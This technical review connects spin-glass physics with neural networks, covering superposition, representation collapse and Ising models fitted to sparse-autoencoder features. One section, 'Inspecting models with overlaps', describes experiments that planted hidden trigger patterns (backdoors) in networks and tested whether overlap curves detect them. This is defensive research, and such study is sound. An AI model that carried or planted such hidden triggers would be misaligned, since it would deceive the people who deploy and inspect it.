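Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, copies the weights of a small trained network into a Hopfield-type model with one spin per neuron. In this model, the connections work in both directions and the spins fluctuate at a chosen temperature. Li draws 1,000 samples of the spins, treats them as replicas, and averages the absolute value of the overlap between each pair. Li repeats this at many temperatures and uses the resulting curve to describe the network.

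The main experiments used networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Each had three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and these 768 neurons served as the spins. At high temperatures, trained and untrained networks gave similar curves. By a temperature of 2.5, the trained networks had visibly larger overlaps, and the difference grew as the temperature fell further. The curves of ten networks trained on the same task were close together.

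The overlaps kept changing after training loss and test accuracy had settled. At training steps 792 and 3,168, one network had the same training loss, about 0.00015, and classified more than 99.9% of test images correctly, but its overlaps rose considerably between those steps. Histograms of the weights did not show the change.

Li attributes the higher overlaps to new metastable states, the valleys in which a glass gets trapped. A simpler explanation is that the spins have become more ordered. If the samples fell into many unrelated valleys, most overlaps would be near zero, whereas a single state and its mirror image would give absolute overlaps near 1.

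Barney, Winer and Galitski support the second reading in *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (2024). They applied the same mapping to networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons that learned all ten digits. They proved that random initial weights give a layered version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Early in training, a few strong patterns emerged from the otherwise random couplings. On cooling, the spins then settled into a single ordered state or its mirror image, rather than freezing into one of many glassy states. The calculation covers only temperatures close to this transition, so more states may exist at lower temperatures.

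Overlaps also depend on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the spins as halving the temperature, so it moves the whole overlap curve to higher temperatures but leaves the frustration index unchanged. We therefore can't directly compare the frustration of networks with different weight sizes by comparing their curves.

### Inspecting models with overlaps

Li proposes using the curves to check a released model for hidden sensitivities, such as a fixed response to a secret pattern. In one test, a network learned to give a fixed response to a random pattern in the 256 numbers entering its hidden layers. Li then rescaled its weights to match the distribution of ordinary random weights. The network's curve still differed clearly from a random network's, so weight size cannot explain the difference in this case.

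Two copies of this network then learned to classify ordinary photographs, one with a learning rate of 0.001 and the other with 0.00001. They reached similar loss and accuracy, but their curves differed. Adding the planted pattern to the inputs damaged the slowly trained copy's performance at strengths that the other copy withstood. In a similar test with zeros and ones, a strong enough pattern reduced the slowly trained network's accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

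The method worked less well when the trigger was a red square in the photograph itself. The planted network was then no more vulnerable than a normal one, and its curve did not change in a similar way. Li suggests that the earlier layers, which convert the image into numbers, had made the square unrecognisable.

A curve on its own is also hard to interpret. Training on only 5% to 20% of the data made the curves look more like those of untrained networks. Giving the network 32 input numbers per image instead of 10 had the same effect for most tasks with three or more digits. Wrong labels in the training data produced overlaps that persisted at higher temperatures. An inspector would therefore need reference networks with the same architecture and a similar task, and even then could not tell from an unusual curve which neurons were responsible.

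Li did not build spin models of convolutional networks or transformers, and notes that simulating the spins of a large model would take too much computation to be practical. One experiment used a transformer to process text from Shakespeare, but only the three ordinary layers after it were modeled as spins. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) suggests measuring overlaps separately for each attention head in a language model as a possible next step.

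Li's replicas are states of a spin model built from the weights alone, whereas Ma compared trained copies. The original network passes each input forward once and never runs the spin model's dynamics, so a low-energy spin state need not resemble the network's response to any image or text.

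## Does storing more features than dimensions cause frustration?

A network in superposition stores d features in a layer with h dimensions, where d is greater than h. Only h directions can be at right angles to each other, so some of the features must interfere.

Measured cosines are always consistent with one another, but the training loss penalises every overlap and so favours right angles between all features. If each pair of features adds its squared overlap to the energy, any single term can be zero, but with more features than dimensions they cannot all be zero at once. The system is therefore frustrated under Cugliandolo's general definition.

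### How much overlap is unavoidable?

The *Welch bound* gives the smallest possible value for the worst overlap between any two of d vectors of length 1 in h dimensions:

worst |cosine| ≥ √((d − h) / (h(d − 1)))

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a short proof:

1. The Gram matrix of the vectors has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d.
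2. At most h of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those h are equal, which makes it d²/h.
3. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting d for the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least d(d − h)/h.
4. There are d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal, so their average square is at least (d − h)/(h(d − 1)). The largest square cannot be below the average.

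For three vectors in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, and three vectors 120 degrees apart reach it. For 3,072 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the bound is about 0.026, which corresponds to an angle of 88.5 degrees.

Small overlaps can still add up. In the larger example, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 2 on average, while its squared overlap with itself is 1. If every feature were active with a random sign, the interference would be stronger than the signal. But if only three features are active, each with strength 1, the interference on any other feature is typically about 0.04.

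Only an *equiangular tight frame* meets the bound exactly. This is a set of vectors in which every pair has the same absolute cosine and the vectors cover all directions evenly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that such frames can exist only if d is at most h(h + 1)/2. Even below that limit, many combinations of d and h have none.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) worked out how many active features a network can read despite the overlaps. In their model, each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network compares each reading with a threshold. If k features are on and no overlap is larger than μ, the reading is at most kμ for a feature that is off and at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for one that is on. A threshold can separate the two as long as (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. With μ = 0.0255,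 this works for any 20 active features. If the active features are chosen at random, the number can be much larger and grows almost in proportion to h. So a network can identify exactly which features are on even if it fails to keep them at right angles.

### Frustrated triples and interference

Counting frustrated triples is a poor way to measure this conflict. For vectors that cover all directions evenly, the cube of the Gram matrix gives the sum of the products c₁₂c₂₃c₁₃ over all triples:

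Σ c₁₂c₂₃c₁₃ = d(r − 1)(r − 2)/6, where r = d/h

In an equiangular tight frame these products differ only in sign, so the formula gives the exact share of frustrated triples:

| Features | Dimensions | Squared overlap of one feature with all others | Frustrated triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 50% |
| 28 | 7 | 3 | 38% |

The most crowded of these arrangements has the most interference but the smallest share of frustrated triples. Using that share to measure crowding would rank the three arrangements in reverse order.

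### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The best-known experiments on this trade-off are by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions wᵢ, and b is a list of biases. Each feature was zero on most inputs and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, sometimes with more weight on important features.

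Without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss is in essence

L = Σ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the interference between them. In this linear case, a network gains nothing by storing more than h features.

The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative overlaps with other features cause no error when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also remove the effect of small positive overlaps, but it weakens the real signal. If features are rare enough that inputs with a single active feature account for most of the loss, the loss is lowest when the feature directions are at obtuse angles to each other.

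Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, two features stored in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and look like an empty input. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and ignores the other, so storing both is better whenever p is below one half. For p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. This result requires the ReLU, because the best linear readout explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

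Elhage and colleagues found more elaborate versions of the same compromise. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into small groups, including these:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
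| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

Groups were often at right angles to each other, so features interfered only with others in their own group. Elhage and colleagues warned that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their toy model.

### Why these solutions are not glassy

These networks balance conflicting demands, but those demands are not random. All the features are equally common and equally important, so every pair contributes the same kind of term to the loss. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to the Thomson problem of arranging equal electric charges on a sphere to minimise their repulsion. The solutions are regular shapes, and rotating one or swapping its features gives an equally good solution. Spins on a triangle that can turn freely in a plane behave similarly when they settle at 120 degrees to one another.

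Training can still end in a poor arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had to fit each of their two-dimensional networks several times and keep the best result. When they made one of the pentagon's five features rarer than the rest, the pentagon first stretched, then abruptly changed into two antipodal pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. This is a jump between two ordered states, like a change from one crystal form of ice to another.

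The ReLU also breaks the gauge symmetry that makes the loop test useful for magnets. Flipping a spin along with the signs of its couplings leaves an Ising model's energy unchanged. Reversing one direction in an antipodal pair leaves the pair's squared overlap unchanged, but the two directions now coincide, so no readout can tell the features apart. The loop test cannot detect this loss because such reversals do not change a loop's sign.

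### Larger systems

With thousands of features, the average interference matters more than the individual shapes. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were active in each input. Narrow networks represented only some of the features and gave the others vectors of almost zero length. The share of represented features rose continuously with width until it reached 100%.

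Guo and colleagues explain this transition by comparing the loss from ignoring a feature with the loss from representing it. Ignoring a feature adds a fixed amount. Representing it adds loss from crosstalk, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the width. The two losses are equal at a width roughly proportional to the number of active features, with a logarithmic correction. Above that width, doubling the width about halves the loss.

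Their theory treats the crosstalk as Gaussian noise whose variance comes from the minimum average overlap in the proof above. It predicts the trained networks' behaviour well, but slightly overestimates their loss once all features are represented. The calculation resembles the estimate of crosstalk in a Hopfield network. It describes a phase transition in a system with unavoidable interference without needing frustrated loops or a rugged energy landscape.

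### A network with disordered weights

An informal experiment from January 2026 produced a more disordered result. Its networks learned to remove noise from a list of d numbers, of which two or three were 1 and the rest were 0. Each network had a single hidden layer of h neurons without biases, and each neuron applied tanh(x)³, which nearly erases small inputs and levels off at ±1 for large ones. The networks trained on an effectively unlimited supply of examples, so a small training set could not have caused the disorder. Ordinary squared error would have favoured a network that always returned zero, because nearly all the correct outputs are zero, so the experimenters adjusted the loss.

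When the networks had more neurons than features, the weights settled on a few values. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, the weights into the hidden layer still clustered around zero and roughly ±1.5, but with some scatter around each value. Rounding every weight to −1, 0 or +1 gave an almost random-looking table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature.

The experimenters' explanation has two steps. First, there are too few neurons to give each feature its own, so features have to share. The loss is lower when the patterns of sharing are less correlated, and a random table keeps correlations low almost as well as any other. An enormous number of solutions are therefore nearly equivalent, and training settles on one of them early. Second, in any random table some pairs of features happen to share more neurons than others. Each weight shifts slightly to compensate for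 its own overlaps, which produces the scatter. The table thus acts as quenched disorder for these small adjustments, although all features are equivalent in the task itself.

Storing more features than dimensions causes frustration in the general sense, since the network cannot give every feature separate neurons. It does not cause frustration in Toulouse's sense, at least for the rounded weights into the hidden layer. According to the theory, all the nonzero entries in a neuron's row have the same sign. A loop that alternates between neurons and features uses two entries from each row it visits, so the product of its signs is always positive. As in the Mattis model, the mixture of signs comes from an arbitrary choice, here one for each neuron, and the real disorder is in which neurons respond to which features.

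Another reason for caution is that the theory is only a sketch. It predicts Gaussian scatter around each value. The cluster at zero looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer clusters had further structure, perhaps because the network was too small or because the theory is incomplete. The experimenters also chose the activation function, loss and layer sizes to make the theory tractable. When they switched to a more common activation function and loss, the weights formed different clouds that were correlated with one another.

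Having many good solutions also does not make a system a glass. For example, the triangular antiferromagnet has exponentially many ground states but never freezes. To show that these networks are glassy, one would have to find barriers between the solutions after accounting for reorderings of the neurons, which give the same network.

### Interference in language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same interference in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A model's output layer has one vector for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and there are far more tokens than dimensions. The mean squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/h, as the Welch bound predicts when d is much larger than h. But random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/h, so this result alone is only weak evidence about how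 training arranged the vectors.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, built a null model from this objection. They calculated the interference that remains for a set of directions under the best possible linear readout, then divided it by the theoretical minimum for that number of features and dimensions. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 published matrices they tested, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from within a model, scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

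The excess seems to come from what the language models learned. Borobia and colleagues used the same recipe to train sparse autoencoders on ten layers of a copy of the model with random weights, and the scores dropped to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. Chance alone therefore produces near-minimal interference, and the informative part is the amount above that level, which measures how unevenly the features share the available dimensions. A high score could mean that many features crowd into one region of the space, but the score does not measure whether their meanings are compatible.

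### Overlap and meaning

These results give interpretability researchers a baseline for judging overlap between features. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, so an overlap of that size between two features needs no explanation. A larger overlap may need one, but a conflict in meaning is only one possible explanation.

In the toy models, even a cosine of −1 between two features does not imply that they conflict. The features are independent by construction, and pointing two of them in opposite directions saves space. Shi and colleagues point out that features which rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference, whatever the reason for that rarity. Two opposite directions might therefore stand for "the door is open" and "the door is closed", or for two unrelated topics that are both uncommon.

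Positive overlaps are also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and others in which features that often occur together had overlapping directions, and each helped the network reconstruct the other. Minimizing the loss does not require such features to be at right angles, so their overlap does not violate a constraint.

Telling whether two features exclude each other or just rarely occur together requires data about the inputs. Two independent features that are each present on 1% of inputs occur together on about one input in 10,000, so a sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such case. The network's activations may not help, because two equally strong features in an antipodal pair cancel out, making the layer look as if neither were present.

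## Can contradictory training examples make representations collapse?

Features in superposition compete because a layer has too few dimensions for all of them. Training examples can also compete, such as when the same photograph appears twice in a dataset, labelled "cat" once and "dog" once. A network cannot match its representation of the photograph to both labels if the labels have different representations. But if the network also learns the label representations, it can remove the conflict by making them the same.

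*Representation collapse* occurs when a network gives nearly the same representation to inputs it should tell apart. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs end up at nearly one point, from dimensional collapse, where they occupy only some of the available dimensions. Both are known hazards of *self-supervised learning*, which uses unlabelled data. A common method is to train a network to give matching representations to two views of the same picture, such as two crops. A network that returns the same vector for every input matches them perfectly.

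Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* that frustration drives collapse. They use "frustration" to mean the fraction of examples that a network cannot classify consistently, not a property of loops.

### Training accuracy that rises and then falls

Yao and colleagues trained one encoder to produce a vector for each image and a second to produce a vector for each label. The loss was the squared distance between an image's vector and the vector of its label. This setup allowed the labels to merge, which cannot happen in an ordinary classifier because each label has a fixed target.

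They trained small networks this way on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, which is unusual because longer training normally improves the fit to the training data. The loss fell throughout training. At first it fell much faster than the smallest distance between two label vectors, but later the two declined together.

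### A model without a network

To explain this, Yao and colleagues removed the network and let every vector move freely. Each of n classes has a label vector vᵢ and N samples. A fraction 1 − r of the samples belong to one class only and have vectors uᵢₐ. The remaining rN samples, with vectors sₐ, are shared by all the classes. The loss is

ℓ = Σ (uᵢₐ − vᵢ)² + Σ (sₐ − vᵢ)²

where the first sum runs over the ordinary samples of every class, and the second pairs every shared sample with every label.

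If r = 0, the classes do not interact. The samples and label of each class converge to the average of their starting points, so the classes stay apart only because nothing pulls them together. If each class has 1,000 samples, and the samples and labels start at random points with equal variance, the label vectors end up about 3% as far apart as they began.

Shared samples change the outcome. Training comes to rest when three conditions hold:

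1. Each ordinary sample sits at its own label, so uᵢₐ = vᵢ.
2. Each shared sample sits at the average of all the labels, v̄.
3. Each label sits at the average of its N samples, so vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄.

The third condition simplifies to r vᵢ = r v̄. If r is above zero, which takes only one shared sample, every label vector must equal the average, so all the classes coincide.

The value of r determines how long this takes. Ordinary samples gather around their class average at a rate γ, which depends on the learning rate. When N is large, each label follows the average of its samples almost immediately, and the shared samples hold it a fraction r of the way towards the common centre. The ordinary samples then follow their label inwards, so the classes approach each other at a rate of about γr. With r = 0.05, collapse is 20 times slower than fitting:

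| Time, in units of 1/γ | Spread of samples within a class | Distance between class averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 86% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 37% |
| 60 | almost 0 | 5% |

The loss is a sum of squares with a single valley and no barriers, so these dynamics are not glassy. The collapsed states lie at the bottom of that valley.

### How well does this explain the experiments?

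The model reproduces the two stages of the loss but not the fall in accuracy. In the model, the samples of each class contract to a point long before the classes meet, so each ordinary sample stays closest to its own label at any finite time. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a repulsion between samples of the same class. Each class would then keep some width, and neighbouring classes would overlap as their centres moved closer together.

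They also did not measure r for either dataset. As a rough guide, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports confirmed label errors in 0.15% of MNIST's test images and 0.54% of CIFAR-10's. If r had these values, collapse would be about 670 times slower than fitting on MNIST and 185 times slower on CIFAR-10.

A wrong label creates a conflict in this model only if the network cannot separate the mislabelled sample from similar ones with a different label. Otherwise, the sample can move to the wrong label. Large networks can fit even random labels, so r depends on the network and the stage of training as well as on the data.

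### Stop-gradient

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) describes a popular remedy for collapse, a self-supervised method called SimSiam. The network processes two views of an image, and a small extra network, the *prediction head*, transforms one of the results before they are compared. Training treats the other result as a fixed target when updating the weights, an operation called *stop-gradient*. With the prediction head but without stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

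Yao and colleagues added a similar head to their model, which they call a *projection head*. It is a single matrix W that acts on samples and labels alike. Each pair of a sample u and a label v now contributes

½(Wu − v)² + ½(Wv − u)²

With stop-gradient, the first term moves only u and W, and the second moves only v and W. If W does not reduce any direction to zero, training rests when Wu = v for ordinary samples, Ws = v̄ for shared ones, and Wvᵢ equals the average of the samples of class i. Applying W to both sides of the last condition gives

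W²vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄

This is the earlier condition with W²vᵢ in place of vᵢ on the left. Subtracting its average over all classes leaves W²(vᵢ − v̄) = (1 − r)(vᵢ − v̄). The classes can therefore stay apart along any direction in which W² multiplies vectors by 1 − r.

For example, two classes on a line can stay apart with r = 0.05 and W = √0.95, or about 0.975. The labels are at 1 and −1, the ordinary samples at 1.026 and −1.026, and the shared samples at 0. The head maps each ordinary sample to its label. The samples of the first class average 0.95 × 1.026 = 0.975, which is also where the head maps the first label, so none of the points move.

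Without stop-gradient, both vectors move in both terms. On a line, the rest conditions then combine to

vᵢ − v̄ = (1 − r)c²(vᵢ − v̄), with c = 2W/(1 + W²)

Since c² is at most 1, the factor (1 − r)c² is less than 1 for any positive r, so the difference must be zero. Yao and colleagues prove the same result for matrices, so the head alone cannot prevent collapse.

In Yao and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a linear head with stop-gradient kept training accuracy high and the label vectors apart for 200 passes through the data. With the same head but no stop-gradient, the label vectors drew together and accuracy fell. These were single runs, and Yao and colleagues warn that random fluctuations could still cause an occasional collapse.

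Stop-gradient makes separation possible but does not guarantee it, because the collapsed state is also a resting point of training. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, ran 10,000 simulations of a simple linear model with stop-gradient, and 18% ended in collapse. They also proved that stop-gradient training does not, in general, descend any smooth function. It therefore has no energy landscape in the physicist's sense, and its resting points need not be minima of an energy function.

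Li, Efros and Pathak found in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* that SimSiam partly collapses if the network is too small for its dataset. This is consistent with the idea that limited capacity creates conflicts between examples, but does not test it directly.

### Collapse without contradictory examples

Yao and colleagues next checked whether their results hold when a learned function produces the sample vectors. They generated two clusters of points in 64 dimensions and trained a linear map to five dimensions, together with two label vectors. To create contradictions, they moved a fraction r of each class's points to the centre of the other class without changing their labels.

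The loss again fell in two stages. With the decay that occurred without contradictions divided out, the rate of the slow stage was proportional to 2r/(1 + r), which is about 0.095 for r = 0.05. This factor is nearly double r because each moved point counts as roughly two conflicts. With stop-gradient, the labels stayed apart and accuracy approached 1 − r, the best possible when the moved points look like members of the other class.

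However, without stop-gradient the label vectors moved closer together even at r = 0. A linear map cannot send all the points of a class to a single point, so some error always remains, and halving every vector cuts that error to a quarter. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by shrinking all the vectors. Uniform shrinking leaves relative positions and classifications unchanged, so a smaller distance between label vectors is evidence of merging only if it has shrunk relative to the spread of the samples.

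Other work also finds collapse without any contradictory labels. Ponce and colleagues prove that in a linear self-supervised model with a penalty on large weights, plain minimisation always ends in collapse. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict an input's representation from a partly masked version of the input, and analyses whether a small representation near the collapsed state will grow or fade. In its linear model, each pattern in the representation grows only if a driving term exceeds a decay term, and doubling the weights of the head halves the ratio between the two. This theory concerns the start of training, when a network may fail to leave the collapsed state, whereas Yao and colleagues describe classes that separate first and merge later. Both mechanisms could be real, so collapse alone is not evidence of contradictory data.

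### Is this frustration?

When the representations collapse, every squared distance in the embedding-only loss is zero. Each term is then at its minimum, so the system is unfrustrated under Cugliandolo's general definition. It is also unfrustrated under Toulouse's loop test, because every term pulls two vectors together, like a positive coupling, and a loop of positive couplings is never frustrated. The collapsed state corresponds to a magnet with all its spins aligned.

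The labels "cat" and "dog" and their shared photograph form a frustrated loop only if we add a negative coupling between the labels. The photograph has positive couplings to both, so the signs around the triangle are then plus, plus and minus. The people training the network want the classes to stay apart, which makes the separation a demanded relation rather than a measured one, but the loss contains no negative coupling to enforce it. The conflict is therefore between what they want and what the loss specifies.

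Fixed labels cannot move together, so a photograph with two labels sits between them and its error never reaches zero. Stop-gradient also preserves the error, without adding a term to the loss. In the example with two classes on a line, the average loss per sample-label pair stays at 0.05, although moving every vector to the same point would reduce it to zero.

### Finding a conflict after training

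When something keeps the classes apart, conflicting examples can measurably change the representations. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained large classifiers with fixed labels after randomly corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of them. The more strongly a network memorised the corrupted examples, the more its representations of unseen images spread out within each class, relative to the distance between classes. The paper describes this as a weakening of *neural collapse*. Despite its name, neural collapse is nearly the opposite of representation collapse, because the samples of each class gather at one point while the classes move as far apart as possible.

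Balestriero and LeCun's self-supervised loss includes a term that separates representations by pushing them towards an even, bell-shaped spread in all directions. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that this term conflicts with the one that makes views of the same image agree. Ambiguous images, whose views disagree most, end up with shorter vectors. In a model trained with a modified spread term, a simple classifier correctly labelled 76.7% of all ImageNet test images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors. Heavily corrupted images and images unlike the training data, such as chest X-rays, also tend to have short vectors, so a short vector does not necessarily indicate a contradiction.

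A full collapse leaves no such trace of the conflict in the final geometry, because it erases the distinction that the conflict concerned. "Cat" and "dog" would be at the same point, with no negative relation between them and no frustrated loop. A model that had learned two names for one thing would look the same.

Copies of the model saved during training could still reveal the contradiction. In the embedding-only model with r = 0.05, the 5% of samples that are shared account for 95% of the loss during the slow stage, so ranking the examples by loss at that stage would identify the contradictory ones. This would not work at the end of training, when every example has a loss near zero.

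Representations can also merge only within each class, and accuracy on the training task may not reveal this. In *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses*, Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied losses that require samples of different classes to be further apart than samples of the same class by some margin. With correct labels, many arrangements are optimal, including ones with separate groups inside a class. Levi and colleagues proved that with random label errors, every optimal arrangement puts each class at a single point.

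They also trained a network on the MNIST digits 0 to 5, labelled only as odd or even. The standard loss merged digits of the same parity. A modified loss, which pulls each image only towards its nearest neighbour of the same class, kept the digits apart. On the unseen digits 6 to 9, the nearest neighbour showed the same digit for 42.3% of images with the modified loss and 35.2% with the standard one. The experiment shows that such merging happens and makes nearest-neighbour matching worse on unseen digits, but it does not show that contradictory labels caused the merging, because it did not add label errors.

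## What do Ising models fitted to internal features reveal?

Hebb's rule sets the couplings in a Hopfield network, and Wendin, Li and their colleagues copied their couplings from trained weights. A researcher can also estimate couplings from a network's activity by recording which features are on or off for many inputs and looking for the Ising model whose spins have the same statistics. Physicists call this the *inverse Ising problem* because they usually start with the couplings and work out the statistics.

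### The inverse problem

Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is on and −1 if it is off. The fitted model gives each combination of values the probability

P(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The exponent is minus the energy, so low-energy combinations are the most common. Each field hᵢ favours one value of a single spin. The fields and the couplings Jᵢⱼ must make the model's averages of every sᵢ and every product sᵢsⱼ match those in the data.

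Many other distributions would match the same averages. Meshulam and Bialek (2024) explain in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* that this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes no structure beyond what the researcher measured. Anything else it implies, such as how often three features are on together, is a prediction the researcher can check.

For two features the solution is a formula:

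J = ¼ ln(p₊₊ p₋₋ / p₊₋ p₋₊)

Here p₊₋, for example, is the share of inputs on which the first feature is on and the second is off. For larger sets of features, the parameters have to be found by search. Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2006), in *Ising models for networks of real neurons*, could solve the problem exactly for up to about 20 spins. Beyond that, they simulated the model, raised each parameter whose average was too low, lowered each whose average was too high, and repeated.

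Fitted couplings avoid one problem with average products, which are large and positive for two rare features even if the features are independent. The coupling between independent features is zero. Writing "off" as 0 instead of −1 multiplies every coupling by four and changes the fields, but it doesn't change the sign of any coupling.

### Why couplings differ from correlations

Two features can be correlated because both are related to a third. For three spins without fields, the average product is

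⟨s₁s₂⟩ = (t₁₂ + t₁₃t₂₃) / (1 + t₁₂t₁₃t₂₃), where t = tanh J

The term t₁₂ comes from the direct coupling, and t₁₃t₂₃ comes from the route through spin 3. If spins 1 and 2 have no coupling but t₁₃ and t₂₃ are both 0.5, their average product is still 0.25. If t₁₂ is 0.25, t₁₃ is 0.5 and t₂₃ is −0.5, the two terms cancel, and spins 1 and 2 are uncorrelated despite their positive coupling.

The signs in the second case are plus, plus and minus, so the triangle is frustrated. In a fitted model, frustration means only that the direct and indirect relations between two features have opposite signs.

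"Direct" here means not explained by the other features in the fit. If two features both depend on something the researcher left out, the model may still couple them.

### Neurons in the retina

Neuroscientists used this method long before interpretability researchers did. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 neurons in a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and noted whether each neuron fired in each window.

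Most correlations between neurons were weak, with 90% of them between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten neurons fired in the same time window several times a minute, which independent neurons would do about once in three weeks. For groups of ten neurons, an Ising model with ten fields and 45 couplings captured about 90% of the total statistical dependence, although it had no terms for interactions among three or more neurons.

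Some couplings differed clearly from the correlations for the same pairs. One pair had a coupling of −0.02 but a correlation of 0.11, because both neurons had strong positive couplings to a third. Another pair had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation. Schneidman and colleagues attribute this to a frustrated triangle, whose other two couplings were 0.09 and −0.11. By the formula above, those two are too weak to cancel the first. If the three spins were isolated, the pair with the 0.13 coupling would still have an average product of about 0.12, so the fields and the other seven neurons must account for most of the difference.

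About 40% of the triangles in these models were frustrated. Tkačik and colleagues found 46% in a model of all 40 neurons, and 53% in models of 120 simulated neurons with similar statistics. If the signs were random and half were negative, 50% of triangles would be frustrated, so these percentages alone provide little evidence about how the retina is organised.

Neither group treated frustration as a fault. Schneidman and colleagues suggested that frustration could give the population several stable patterns instead of letting it freeze into one, and that this might help to correct errors, as in a Hopfield network. In the 40-neuron model, Tkačik and colleagues found four stable patterns besides complete silence. The retina's activity fell into the same patterns at the same moments each time the film played.

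Meshulam and Bialek warn that a coupling in the fitted model need not correspond to a physical connection between two neurons. They also warn that the model describes only how often each pattern of activity occurs, not how one pattern leads to the next, so the activity need not move toward lower fitted energy. Both warnings apply equally to features in an artificial network.

### Grouping sparse autoencoder features

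In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fitted Ising models to the features of sparse autoencoders to find groups of features that together represent one concept. They were not looking for inconsistencies.

Some concepts, such as temperature, colour or the day of the week, take many related values. A language model often represents these values along a curved line or surface, which Bhalla and colleagues call a *manifold*. A sparse autoencoder has only straight directions to work with, so it needs several features to cover one manifold. There are three ways to divide the work:

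| Regime | How the features cover the manifold | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | a few features are all active everywhere on it | positive |
| Tiling ("shattering") | each feature is active in its own region | negative |
| Dilution | overlapping sets of features are active in each region | both signs |

To find the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active. They then fitted a model that predicts each feature's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty on large couplings. Predicting one feature at a time avoids summing over every combination of features. An algorithm then grouped strongly coupled features, ignoring the signs of the couplings.

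The first test of the method used artificial data with 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from several manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The autoencoders had 512 features and kept only the k strongest active on each input, with k between 3 and 25. A small set of features captured each manifold best when k was about 4. The couplings divided most cleanly into blocks, one for each manifold, when k was between about 8 and 16, so the method could find groups even when the autoencoder had not captured the manifolds compactly.

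However, the signs of the couplings are hard to interpret because the autoencoder fixes the number of active features. If exactly k features are active, the states of 511 features determine the state of the last one. A fitted model can capture this constraint by making all the couplings more negative. Weak negative couplings may therefore reflect the constraint, regardless of what the features represent.

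### The test on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Its autoencoders were mostly in the dilution regime and needed many more features for each manifold than it had dimensions.

To compare ways of grouping features, they used three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and took the three most relevant features of each. Five measures of similarity gave different results:

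| Measure | Separated the three groups? |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active when another is) | among the clearest |
| Pointwise mutual information | less clearly |
| Cosine between directions | no |
| Correlation of activation strengths | no |

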